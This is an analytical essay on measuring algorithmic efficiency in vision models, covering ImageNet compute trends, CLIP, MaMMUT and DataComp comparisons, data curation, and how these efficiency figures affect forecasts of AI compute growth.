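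Some findings from such experiments do hold at a larger scale. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT to predict the colours of hidden image patches before giving it any labels, which raised its ImageNet accuracy by two points to 79.9%. They used JFT-300M for this but found similar gains with only ImageNet's images. Zhai and colleagues found that the same kind of curve relates error to compute both on their much larger datasets and on subsets of ImageNet-21k with 1 million to 13 million images.

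BiT's developers also used ImageNet to choose how to rescale the signals inside their networks. They trained four versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, then fine-tuned each one on VTAB, a collection of 19 other tasks, with 1,000 training images per task. The versions in the table with weight standardization also rescale the network's weights.

| Signal rescaling | Weight standardization | ImageNet (%) | Average on 19 tasks (%) |
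|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | No | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| Batch normalization | Yes | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Group normalization | No | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Group normalization | Yes | 76.0 | 70.4 |

The last version was best on both measures, and Kolesnikov and colleagues used it for all their large models. It beat ordinary batch normalization by only 0.4 points on ImageNet but by 2.7 points on the 19 tasks, so ImageNet accuracy alone would have made the choice look unimportant. The third version came last on ImageNet by more than five points but second on the 19 tasks. The developers could find a method that worked on 300 million images by training on ImageNet, but they needed scores from other tasks to see how much it helped.

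## Measuring efficiency when models are pretrained on web data

Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same images, but developers who pretrain on web data also choose the data. Anyone repeating the experiment with web-pretrained models must therefore decide whether better data counts as progress.

### Fixed data and free data

The new experiment would need a target to replace AlexNet's accuracy. A natural choice is the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. That model scores 75.5%, and the best CLIP model scores 76.2%. A downstream score, such as the mean IoU of a segmenter built on the backbone, would also work. The experimenter would then look for the least compute a later method needs to reach the target.

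In a fixed-data measurement, the old and new methods train on the same dataset. In a free-data measurement, each method uses the data its developers chose. If C(method, data) is the compute needed to reach the target:

Fixed-data gain = C(old method, same data) / C(new method, same data)

Free-data gain = C(old method, old data) / C(new method, new data)

Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute on the old data and 20 on the new data, and the new method needs 10 on the new data. If the data is allowed to change, the efficiency gain is 10-fold, the product of a 5-fold gain from the data and a 2-fold gain from the method. Comparing both methods on the new data would show only the 2-fold gain.

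*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) shows that fixed-data and free-data measurements can disagree completely. DataComp is a competition in which participants change only the dataset, while the architecture, training code and compute stay the same. A ViT-L/14 trained on the organisers' best dataset, DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion image–text pairs, reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model, with the same training procedure and compute. Because only the data differed, a free-data measurement would count the whole improvement as progress, while a fixed-data measurement would count none of it.

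The fixed-data gain is more comparable to the 44-fold figure, while the free-data gain is more useful for estimating how much compute a given level of performance takes in practice. Both need a precise definition of "data", because participants in DataComp's main track choose which pairs to train on from the same pool of 12.8 billion. Choosing well counts as part of the method only if the dataset is the pool rather than the chosen pairs.

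### When the curves cross

Even with the data fixed, the gain can depend heavily on the target score. In an invented example, the error of an old and a new method falls with compute C as follows:

Old error = C^(−0.10)

New error = 1.5 × C^(−0.15)

The new method starts out worse but improves faster. Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach a given error.

| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Efficiency gain |
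|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 165 | 450 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 9,537 | 6,712 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 9,765,625 | 682,000 | 14 |

The curves cross at an error of 0.44, where both methods need about 3,300 units of compute. An experimenter would report that the new method needs nearly three times as much compute if the target error were 0.6, but a 14-fold saving if it were 0.2. The gain grows about tenfold each time the target error halves, so a single number can't describe it.

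Some gains in language models also depend on scale. For the ImageNet figures, the choice of accuracy target matters less if the methods' curves are roughly parallel, but Hernandez and Brown checked only two targets.

### CLIP and MaMMUT on open datasets

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) measured such curves for CLIP and MaMMUT. Both models learn to match images with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions.

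The researchers used 15 model configurations, with five sizes of image encoder and three patch sizes, and trained them on between 1.28 million and about 3 billion image–text pairs. They tuned the batch size and learning rate for each run, because poor settings could make a method look inefficient. For each level of compute, they kept the model with the lowest error and fitted this curve to the results:

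error(C) = A × (C + B)^(−α) + E

E is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. B flattens the curve at very low compute, where models do little better than guessing. To test the fit, the researchers fitted the curve only to runs below a certain amount of compute and used it to predict the results of larger runs. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion DataComp pairs, the curve predicts 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Gadre and colleagues had measured 79.2%.

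The paper lists the fitted values, so readers can calculate the efficiency gain at any error. The table shows the gain for zero-shot ImageNet classification after training on DataComp-1B.

| Target error (%) | CLIP, exaflops | MaMMUT, exaflops | MaMMUT's efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 14 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 89 | 90 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 350 | 270 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 2.2 |

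The gains are approximate because the published values are rounded, and the last row for CLIP lies beyond the runs used in the fit. The compute counts also seem to cover only forward passes, since they come to about 167 billion operations per image-text pair for CLIP's ViT-L/14, roughly what one forward pass takes. Full training would need about three times as much compute, but the gains would be the same.

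Nezhurina and colleagues found that the curves cross between 10 and 100 exaflops for both ImageNet classification and retrieving images from captions. This held on all three datasets they tried: DataComp-1B, DFN and Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION's collection). Counting backward passes, that is roughly 10 to 100 times the compute of a standard ResNet-50 run on ImageNet. A researcher who compared the two methods using only as much compute as an ImageNet run would therefore choose CLIP, which is the worse method for large runs.

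When the models are fine-tuned for segmentation on ADE20K, the curves cross at only about 1 exaflop. Between 1 and 10 exaflops, MaMMUT is therefore more efficient for training a segmentation backbone but less efficient for training a zero-shot classifier.

A training run at larger scale gave MaMMUT a smaller advantage than the curves predict. A MaMMUT ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion pairs scored 80.3%, below the predicted 82.0%. It beat the corresponding CLIP model by 1.1 points but used 21% more compute. On CLIP's fitted curve, gaining 1.1 points at that level takes about 1.7 times the compute, so MaMMUT was about 1.4 times as efficient (1.7 / 1.21) instead of the predicted 2.3 times. The researchers attribute the shortfall to repeated data. The curves describe training on mostly new pairs, but this run went through the dataset about nine times.

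Nezhurina and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that judges each image–caption pair separately instead of picking the right caption from the whole batch. Google's SigLIP model has a published score of 80.4%, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP, but it processed three times as many pairs in training and used a different dataset. When both methods trained on DataComp-1B, SigLIP was no more efficient than CLIP. If that result is right, the published lead comes from data and compute, and an estimate of algorithmic progress based on the two released models would be badly wrong.

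### Gains from better data

The fitted CLIP curve also gives a rough estimate of how much compute DataComp saves. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 used about 2,140 exaflops to reach 75.5%. On DataComp-1B, the curve reaches that accuracy at about 410 exaflops, or about 5 times less compute. The same model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, scored 73.1%, and matching that score on DataComp-1B takes about 11 times less compute. Both estimates of the savings may be slightly high, because the curve assumes the best model size for each compute budget.

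Gadre and colleagues report a 9-fold reduction in training compute from a different comparison. Their model reached 79.2%, while a larger CLIP model trained on LAION-2B reached 78.5%. The larger model processed nearly three times as many image-text pairs during training and used nine times as much compute.

This count leaves out the compute spent on choosing the data. DataComp-1B combines two filters. One uses OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well each caption fits its image and keeps the best 30% of the pool. The other groups images by their CLIP features and keeps the groups that contain ImageNet training photographs. Scoring the pool takes a forward pass for each of 12.8 billion pairs. Training ran both forward and backward passes on the same number of pairs, so scoring adds about a third to the total. This reduces the 9-fold saving to about 7-fold, or to about 4-fold if the original training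 of CLIP counts too. However, this extra compute can be spread over many users, as with a backbone.

The second filter is also a reason to be cautious about using ImageNet as the target, because it selects web images that resemble ImageNet's, and part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. The combined filter improved the average over 38 tasks from 62.1% without filtering to 66.3%. But the filter used for LAION-2B gave slightly better results on retrieval, 62.0% compared with 60.8% for the combined filter.

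The best filter also changes with the amount of training. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy at DataComp's four scales, where the pool and the model grow along with the compute.

| Pairs processed | No filter (%) | CLIP score only (%) | CLIP score and ImageNet-like images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 128 million | 17.6 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
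| 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 76.4 | 79.2 |

Adding the ImageNet filter lowers accuracy at the smallest scale but raises it at the others. Gadre and colleagues found that filters usually rank similarly at different scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so small experiments are still informative. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) emphasizes the exceptions and argues that developers need to know how much compute they will train with before they choose a filter. A strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. The gain from better data therefore varies with the scale of training, as does the gain from a better method, and a single multiplier can't describe it.

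Developers can also select data during training. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, describe a method called JEST that does this with two models. One is the model in training, and the other is a reference model that has already learned from a smaller, carefully filtered dataset. A pair is worth learning from if the model in training still gets it wrong and the reference model gets it right, so JEST scores data by the difference between the two models' losses:

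learnability = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Pairs with wrong captions score low because both models fail on them, and easy pairs score low because both succeed. The incorrect captions for each image come from the other pairs in the batch, so JEST builds each batch in 16 steps, and at each step it favours pairs that are most useful alongside those already chosen. At its strictest setting, it picks 32,768 of 327,680 pairs.

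With this setting, JEST needed 0.67 billion training pairs to match an ordinary run on 3 billion, a 4.5-fold reduction. In the headline result, the best version used 13 times fewer training steps to match a SigLIP model trained on 40 billion pairs.

However, scoring so many candidates takes a lot of compute. When JEST discards 80% of them, each step takes 2.3 times as many operations as a step of ordinary training, even if the reference model's scores are already stored. So although JEST needs 13 times fewer steps, it uses only 5 to 6 times less compute. Evans and colleagues reduced the extra compute per step to 10% of an ordinary step by scoring the images at low resolution and training on half of each batch at low resolution. This version needed 11 times fewer steps and about 10 times less compute.

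The 10-fold figure includes scoring but apparently not the training of the reference model. It also doesn't fully match either kind of measurement, because JEST draws its training pairs from a fixed pool of Google's web data but uses a reference model trained on a better dataset. The best results required enlarging that dataset from about 100 million pairs to about 700 million. In a strict fixed-data comparison, the older method would need access to the same filtered pairs.

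### Gains from better training methods

Papers on image–text training usually report higher accuracy rather than lower compute. For example, *AMORLIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports relative improvements over CLIP of up to 12.24%. Converting such a result into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much CLIP would have improved with more compute.

*ITO* (2026) modifies CLIP training by making two altered copies of each image and matching both to the same caption. It also adds a small network that combines image and text features during training and is discarded afterwards. Processing two copies more than doubles the compute, so the paper compares ITO with a CLIP model trained for twice as long. Both used YFCC15M, a dataset of about 15 million image-caption pairs.

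| Method | Epochs | Relative compute | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30 | 1.0 | 36.4 |
| CLIP | 60 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| ITO | 30 | 2.3 | 44.3 |
| ITO | 60 | 4.6 | 45.3 |

Doubling CLIP's training schedule added 0.9 points. ITO used 15% more compute than the longer CLIP run and scored 7.0 points higher, so extra compute can't explain the improvement. CLIP's accuracy falls late in training on this dataset because it overfits, so more epochs might never close the gap. Even if each doubling kept adding 0.9 points, CLIP would need nearly eight more doublings, or over 200 times the compute, to catch up. ITO's advantage here is mainly that it learns more from a small dataset.

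ITO's advantage shrinks on DataComp-1B. After one epoch, ITO scored 65.9% on ImageNet and CLIP scored 63.1%. The paper's abstract describes the comparisons at this scale as using identical compute, but by the paper's own timings, ITO took about 2.2 times as long to train.

The paper's other results suggest that training CLIP for the same amount of time would have worked just as well. Training CLIP for ten epochs instead of one raised its average over 26 classification tasks from 54.2% to 63.7%, or about 2.9 points per doubling of training. At that rate, 2.2 times the compute would bring CLIP to about 57.5%, slightly above ITO's 56.6% after one epoch. This is a rough interpolation between two runs, but it suggests that ITO is no more efficient than CLIP in short runs on a billion pairs, despite its large advantage on 15 million.

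The choice of score can matter as much as the amount of data. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods with the same ViT-B/16 backbone, the same 92 million image-caption pairs and the same number of pairs processed. LeVLJEPA predicts a caption's features from its image and an image's features from its caption, without using mismatched pairs. The last column shows the accuracy of a small language model that answers questions about images using the frozen backbone.

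| Method | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) | Linear probe, ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mean IoU) | Questions about images, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.3 | 65.8 | 20.9 | 49.4 |
| SigLIP | 50.8 | 66.3 | 19.2 | 47.7 |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.5 | 65.4 | 23.2 | 54.1 |

The last two columns reverse the zero-shot ranking. LeVLJEPA would count as a step backwards if the target were zero-shot accuracy, but as progress if it were segmentation. Linear-probe scores barely differ among the three. In DataComp, by contrast, zero-shot and linear-probe scores had a rank correlation above 0.99, probably because the models were all trained with the same method and differed only in their data. Zero-shot accuracy therefore seems a better target for comparing datasets than for comparing training methods.

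Kuhn and colleagues also found SigLIP 3.5 points ahead of CLIP on zero-shot ImageNet, whereas Nezhurina and colleagues found no advantage. The results may differ because Kuhn and colleagues used standard settings for both methods, while Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the settings for each run. It is still unclear whether SigLIP does better or worse than CLIP when both are trained on the same data.

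### Architectures at web scale

The Vision Transformer's 2- to 4-fold saving in compute was measured against ResNets, which were already several years old. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks. The NFNets were pretrained on JFT-4B, a Google dataset of about 4 billion labelled images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The transformers in the table were pretrained on the slightly smaller JFT-3B, and their training times are estimates for the same type of chip as the NFNets.

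| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pretraining, TPUv4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

The convolutional network matches the transformers in about the same number of core-hours, so the earlier 2- to 4-fold gain seems to have come largely from comparing transformers with an outdated convolutional network. However, core-hours depend on the chip as well as the number of operations, and Smith and colleagues note that they had optimised NFNets for this chip. On the previous generation of the chip, NFNet-F7+ would take somewhat longer than ViT-g/14. They conclude that compute and data matter more than the choice between sensible architectures.

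Other architectural gains shrink at web scale but do not disappear. *CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution with a transformer's attention. Trained on ImageNet alone, CoAtNet-1 scores 85.1%, two points more than the plain transformer DeiT-B, with half as many operations per image. After pretraining on JFT-3B, a CoAtNet model reportedly matches the accuracy of ViT-G/14, another plain transformer, with two-thirds of the computation. The comparisons use different model sizes and training recipes, but they suggest that built-in assumptions about images help less when training images are plentiful.

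*DRIP* (Peng and Kumar, 2025) tested the same architectural change both on ImageNet from scratch and in CLIP training. DRIP merges similar image patches partway through a Vision Transformer, so the later layers have less to process. The versions in the table differ in how many patches they merge and after which layer.

| Version | Billion operations per image | ImageNet from scratch (%) | CLIP, zero-shot ImageNet (%) |
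|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT-B/16 | 11.3 | 76.8 | 33.7 |
| 4-fold merging after layer 4 | 8.5 | 76.2 | 33.5 |
| 10-fold merging after layer 5 | 8.0 | 76.8 | 33.2 |
| 10-fold merging after layer 4 | 6.8 | 76.5 | 32.0 |
| 4-fold merging after layer 2 | 6.4 | 75.8 | 30.8 |

On ImageNet, tenfold merging after layer 4 removes 40% of the operations and loses only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. In CLIP training, which uses captions, it loses 1.7 points. Fourfold merging after layer 4 loses 0.6 points on ImageNet but almost none in CLIP training. Someone who chose between them by training on ImageNet would pick the version that does worse in CLIP training.

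The CLIP runs used only 26 million image-text pairs, and the paper reports a single run of each version, so the details may not hold at larger scale. Still, every version that saves compute on ImageNet also saves compute in CLIP training. The experiment supports using ImageNet to find promising ways to save compute, but not to estimate how much they reduce accuracy on web data.

### Why there is no yearly trend

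None of the works discussed here gives a yearly efficiency trend for web-pretrained vision models, but two points allow a crude free-data estimate. If DataComp-1B reduced the compute needed to match CLIP's 75.5% accuracy by a factor of 5 between early 2021 and April 2023, the halving time was about 11 months. Progress wasn't steady, however, since LAION-2B, released between the two, was worse than OpenAI's original data on this measure. The estimate also relies on a single accuracy target and on a dataset whose creators selected images that resemble ImageNet's. A fixed-data comparison over the same period would show no efficiency gain, because the method didn't change.

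A proper series of efficiency measurements is hard to build, partly because many of the datasets are private. OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, and Google hasn't released JFT or WebLI, which it used to train its Vision Transformers and SigLIP. Outsiders can't retrain an old method on new data or a new method on old data, so they can't tell how much of these models' progress came from better methods and how much from better data.

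Public datasets often shrink over time, because their creators usually distribute lists of web addresses instead of the images, and the links stop working. *Nomic Embed Vision* (2024) reports that its developers could obtain only 1.5 billion of the 2 billion pairs in DFN-2B, a filtered dataset from 2023. Nezhurina and colleagues later got 1.4 billion. When Kuhn and colleagues downloaded DataComp's second-largest filtered dataset, only 92 million of its roughly 140 million pairs were left, and they warn that their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. In a yearly series, such losses could make later methods look less efficient than they are.

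Test images can also end up in the training data. Gadre and colleagues compared 16.8 billion downloaded images with their test sets, flagged about 3% as near-duplicates and removed them. Smith and colleagues likewise removed near-duplicates of ImageNet images from JFT-4B. If developers remove duplicates in some years but not in others, part of an apparent efficiency gain may come from memorising test images. Even with duplicates removed, ImageNet can influence which training data is chosen, as in DFN, where the model that selected the image-text pairs had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and COCO.

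Researchers could avoid most of these problems by storing one cleaned dataset and retraining each year's methods on it. This would give a fixed-data trend, though not a free-data one. It would also take a lot of compute, because locating a crossing requires many runs of different sizes for every method. Nezhurina and colleagues used about 2.3 million GPU-hours, most of them to compare CLIP with MaMMUT.

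## What the ImageNet figure can support in a forecast

There is no yearly efficiency trend available for web-pretrained vision models, so the ImageNet figures remain the main ones for vision. Forecasters mostly use them, though, to predict the progress of the largest AI systems. They multiply the growth in physical training compute by an efficiency gain to get effective compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month figure as an example of the repeated gains that AI scaling depends on, but adds that no single number applies to all of AI.

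### From AlexNet to the largest training runs

Hernandez and Brown did this calculation themselves. The compute behind the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold (the 44-fold gain came in 2019, with EfficientNet). Multiplying the two gives:

300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

The estimate concerns a hypothetical developer in 2018 who can use more compute, a larger network, more data and some tuning, but is limited to the methods of 2012. To match the best systems of 2018, this developer would need an estimated 25 times the compute those systems used, or 7.5 million times the compute of the largest runs in 2012.

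Hernandez and Brown restrict the claim to "capabilities of interest", which they define as training runs close to the largest size seen in 2018. The 300,000-fold growth in training compute applies to such runs by definition, but the 25-fold efficiency gain has to be assumed. Their examples are AlphaZero (board games), OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) and language systems. None is an image classifier, so the calculation assumes that methods improved about as much for games and language as for ImageNet. It also assumes that the gain doesn't depend on scale, because they measured it on runs no larger than AlexNet's and applied it to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger.

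An error in the efficiency gain matters less here than one might expect, because physical compute contributes about four-fifths of the doublings in effective compute. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, while efficiency improved 25-fold, or fewer than five. With a nine-month halving time, efficiency would have improved 256-fold over six years and effective compute would have grown 77 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown call their estimate speculative and decline to predict whether the trends will continue.

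### The case for borrowing a vision figure

Hernandez and Brown think 25-fold is probably too low for the largest systems. They credit the gain to relatively task-agnostic techniques and point out that it excludes the first creation of a capability, which they suggest might be worth 100-fold or more. For example, they say DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to reach AlphaGo's level at Go by scaling alone. It is plausible that 25-fold is too low, but the 100-fold and 1,000-fold figures are guesses, since nobody trained the scaled-up systems. Converting a one-off gain of this kind into a yearly rate would also require knowing how often such steps occur.

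The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months, and the compute needed to match ResNet-50's about every 17. This similarity is another argument for borrowing the figure, because a rate that doesn't depend on the target is more likely to hold for larger systems. But the ResNet-50 check was imprecise. The reported tenfold gain over four years would be a halving every 14 months, and the 23-fold gain implied by the compute figures would be one every 11 months. Progress may well have been faster at the harder target, as Erdil and Besiroglu's regression also suggests.

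The strongest evidence against using the vision rate elsewhere comes from the same paper, which measures compute savings on other tasks.

| Task | Older and newer system | Efficiency gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
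| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The Go and Dota results cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group, so Hernandez and Brown don't treat them as comparable long-run rates. The translation results are harder to dismiss. If a 61-fold gain every three years had applied to the largest training runs, effective compute would have grown 1.1 billion-fold by 2018 instead of 7.5 million-fold. But both translation comparisons end with the Transformer, so they largely measure the effect of one invention, and a short period that ends with a breakthrough usually exaggerates the long-run pace.

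All of these tasks had received heavy investment and seen large progress, so their rates may not apply to tasks that haven't, such as some kinds of reasoning. Hernandez and Brown call generalisation to other tasks "a highly interesting open question". The choice of tasks could matter a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers in which around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while the rest had typically improved at least as fast as Moore's law. A rate taken from a famous benchmark probably comes from the half that improved.

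### Agreement with language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the regression approach to 231 language models, tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They fitted this formula to each model's loss:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the number of weights and D_eff is the amount of training text, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times text, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The estimated doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

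Ho and colleagues note that their estimate for language falls within the interval for computer vision. This is weak confirmation, because the vision interval runs from about 4 to 25 months and would have contained almost any plausible result. The 16-month figure lies outside the language interval unless they pool the ten best of about 90 versions of their formula, which widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

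The two regressions aren't independent either. Ho and colleagues took their method from the vision study, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both. Newer models tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute with this kind of regression, so both estimates could be wrong in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this correlation could reduce the language estimate by about a factor of ten over the whole period.

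A measurement at a fixed target gives a more useful comparison with AlexNet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. The number of operations needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of only 44 over a period of the same length. One figure measures training time and the other operations, but they suggest that training efficiency improved faster for language models than for image classifiers at a similarly modest target.

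### What the range means over five years

If the compute needed for a given result halves every T months, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(60/T) over five years. The table shows this factor for the vision and language estimates.

| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fixed target | 16 | 1.7 | 13 |
| ImageNet, regression | 9 | 2.5 | 102 |
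| Slow end of its interval | 25 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Fast end of its interval | 4 | 8.0 | 33,000 |
| Language models, regression | 8.4 | 2.7 | 141 |
| Slow end of its interval | 14.3 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Fast end of its interval | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10,000 |

The five-year gains projected from the two headline ImageNet figures differ by a factor of about eight, but those projected from the two ends of the regression's interval differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Rounding the fast end from 3.55 months to 4 lowers its projected gain from 122,000 to 33,000.

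How much this affects a forecast depends on whether physical compute is growing too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, or 3,125-fold over five years. If efficiency improves at the rate given by the 16-month figure, effective compute would grow about 42,000-fold over the same period. With the nine-month figure, it would reach that level in 4.2 years instead of five, and across the whole interval the time ranges from 2.9 to 5.5 years. A forecast of when the largest runs will pass some level of effective compute can therefore still be useful with a poor efficiency estimate, if hardware spending keeps growing.

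*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes such a forecast, multiplying gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year. Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by each of the two ImageNet rates gives 8-fold and 13-fold growth a year, on either side of that figure.

An industry-wide growth rate hides large differences between developers. For language models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. The ImageNet figures come from published methods, so they can't show how far ahead a developer with unpublished methods might be.

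Efficiency matters much more in forecasts that hold compute constant. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress without additional compute or researchers. In their model this happens if the product of three terms exceeds 1:

(efficiency growth ÷ growth in research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

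All three terms are proportional changes. The first is about 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, which they think is probably too high.

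If an ImageNet rate replaces their efficiency growth, the threshold becomes 18% with a halving time of nine months, 33% with 16 months and 51% with 25 months. In all three cases, the model still implies no self-sustaining acceleration. With a halving time of four months, the threshold falls to 8% and the model does imply it. This substitution is only an illustration, since the figure for growth in research effort is for companies that build language models. But it shows that an interval as wide as the one for ImageNet can't establish whether progress would sustain its own acceleration.

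Tadepalli finds the same sensitivity in a simulation. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model concerns the compute needed to run AI systems, not to train them, so using a training figure in it requires a further assumption. Hernandez and Brown offer a little support for that assumption. In vision, the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months, and at ResNet-50's accuracy every 13 months, though each figure comes from a single pair of networks.

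### Gains that grow with scale

All of these calculations assume that the efficiency gain is the same multiple for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for language models by retraining them with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most of the innovations each gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

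Techniques seem to overlap in a similar way on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold saving from batch normalization and a 4.3-fold saving from GoogLeNet's design. Together these would multiply to a 60-fold saving, more than the 44-fold gain from all the techniques combined. The comparison is rough because the savings apply to different accuracy targets, but a forecaster who multiplies the savings from individual techniques is likely to overestimate the total.

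The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run, the total might be only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in ten years under Moore's law.

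Those large numbers are long extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the results are sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves with compute. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap.

If efficiency gains really do grow with scale, a measured rate of progress can depend almost entirely on which starting method is used for comparison. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same modern transformer with more compute every year. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, which is close to the 16-month doubling time in the ImageNet trend. Its gain over a slightly simpler transformer would stay at twofold.

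Published vision models used more compute over time, so if a new method's advantage grows with compute, the regression behind the nine-month figure could attribute part of that growth to progress over time. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise that some methods help only at large scale, and cite an experiment in which a tiny Vision Transformer performed poorly when it had only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989. The 16-month figure doesn't have this problem, because its target stayed at AlexNet's accuracy and each gain came from a different network that needed less compute.

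Some forecasters can easily account for scale dependence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this dependence wouldn't change its results, because a gain that rises as a power of compute is equivalent to faster growth in investment. But if compute stopped growing, the scale-dependent part of the efficiency gain would stop too, whereas a forecast based on a constant halving time would keep adding it every year.

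To measure how efficiency gains in vision depend on compute, researchers would have to train and tune AlexNet-era networks, ResNets and transformers at many compute budgets. ImageNet's 1.28 million images are too few for this, since accuracy approaches a ceiling long before budgets become large. They would need a public web-scale dataset, like those used to compare CLIP with MaMMUT, where the better model changed as compute increased.

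### Better methods that need more compute to work

Cunningham and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the language-model experiments. Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on the quality of algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues call this model misspecified and contrast it with an extreme alternative:

Usual model: capability = A × T

Alternative: capability = min(A, T) × T

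In the alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. With A at 1,000, doubling T to 200 would increase capability to 40,000.

They consider the evidence against the usual model conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments with such small networks. They also set the problem aside in their own calibration, which still relies on the usual model. But they raise an important alternative explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing budgets made such methods worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

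The ImageNet record gives this explanation some support. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed for devices with little computing power, raised the efficiency gain from 4.3-fold to 25-fold. The overall 44-fold gain exceeds the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for language models at small scale. The 16-month figure may therefore be a better guide to what research can achieve with fixed compute than to the largest training runs, although forecasters first applied it to those runs. But the figure comes from one task, and the network designers were mainly trying to reduce the compute needed to run their models rather than to train them.

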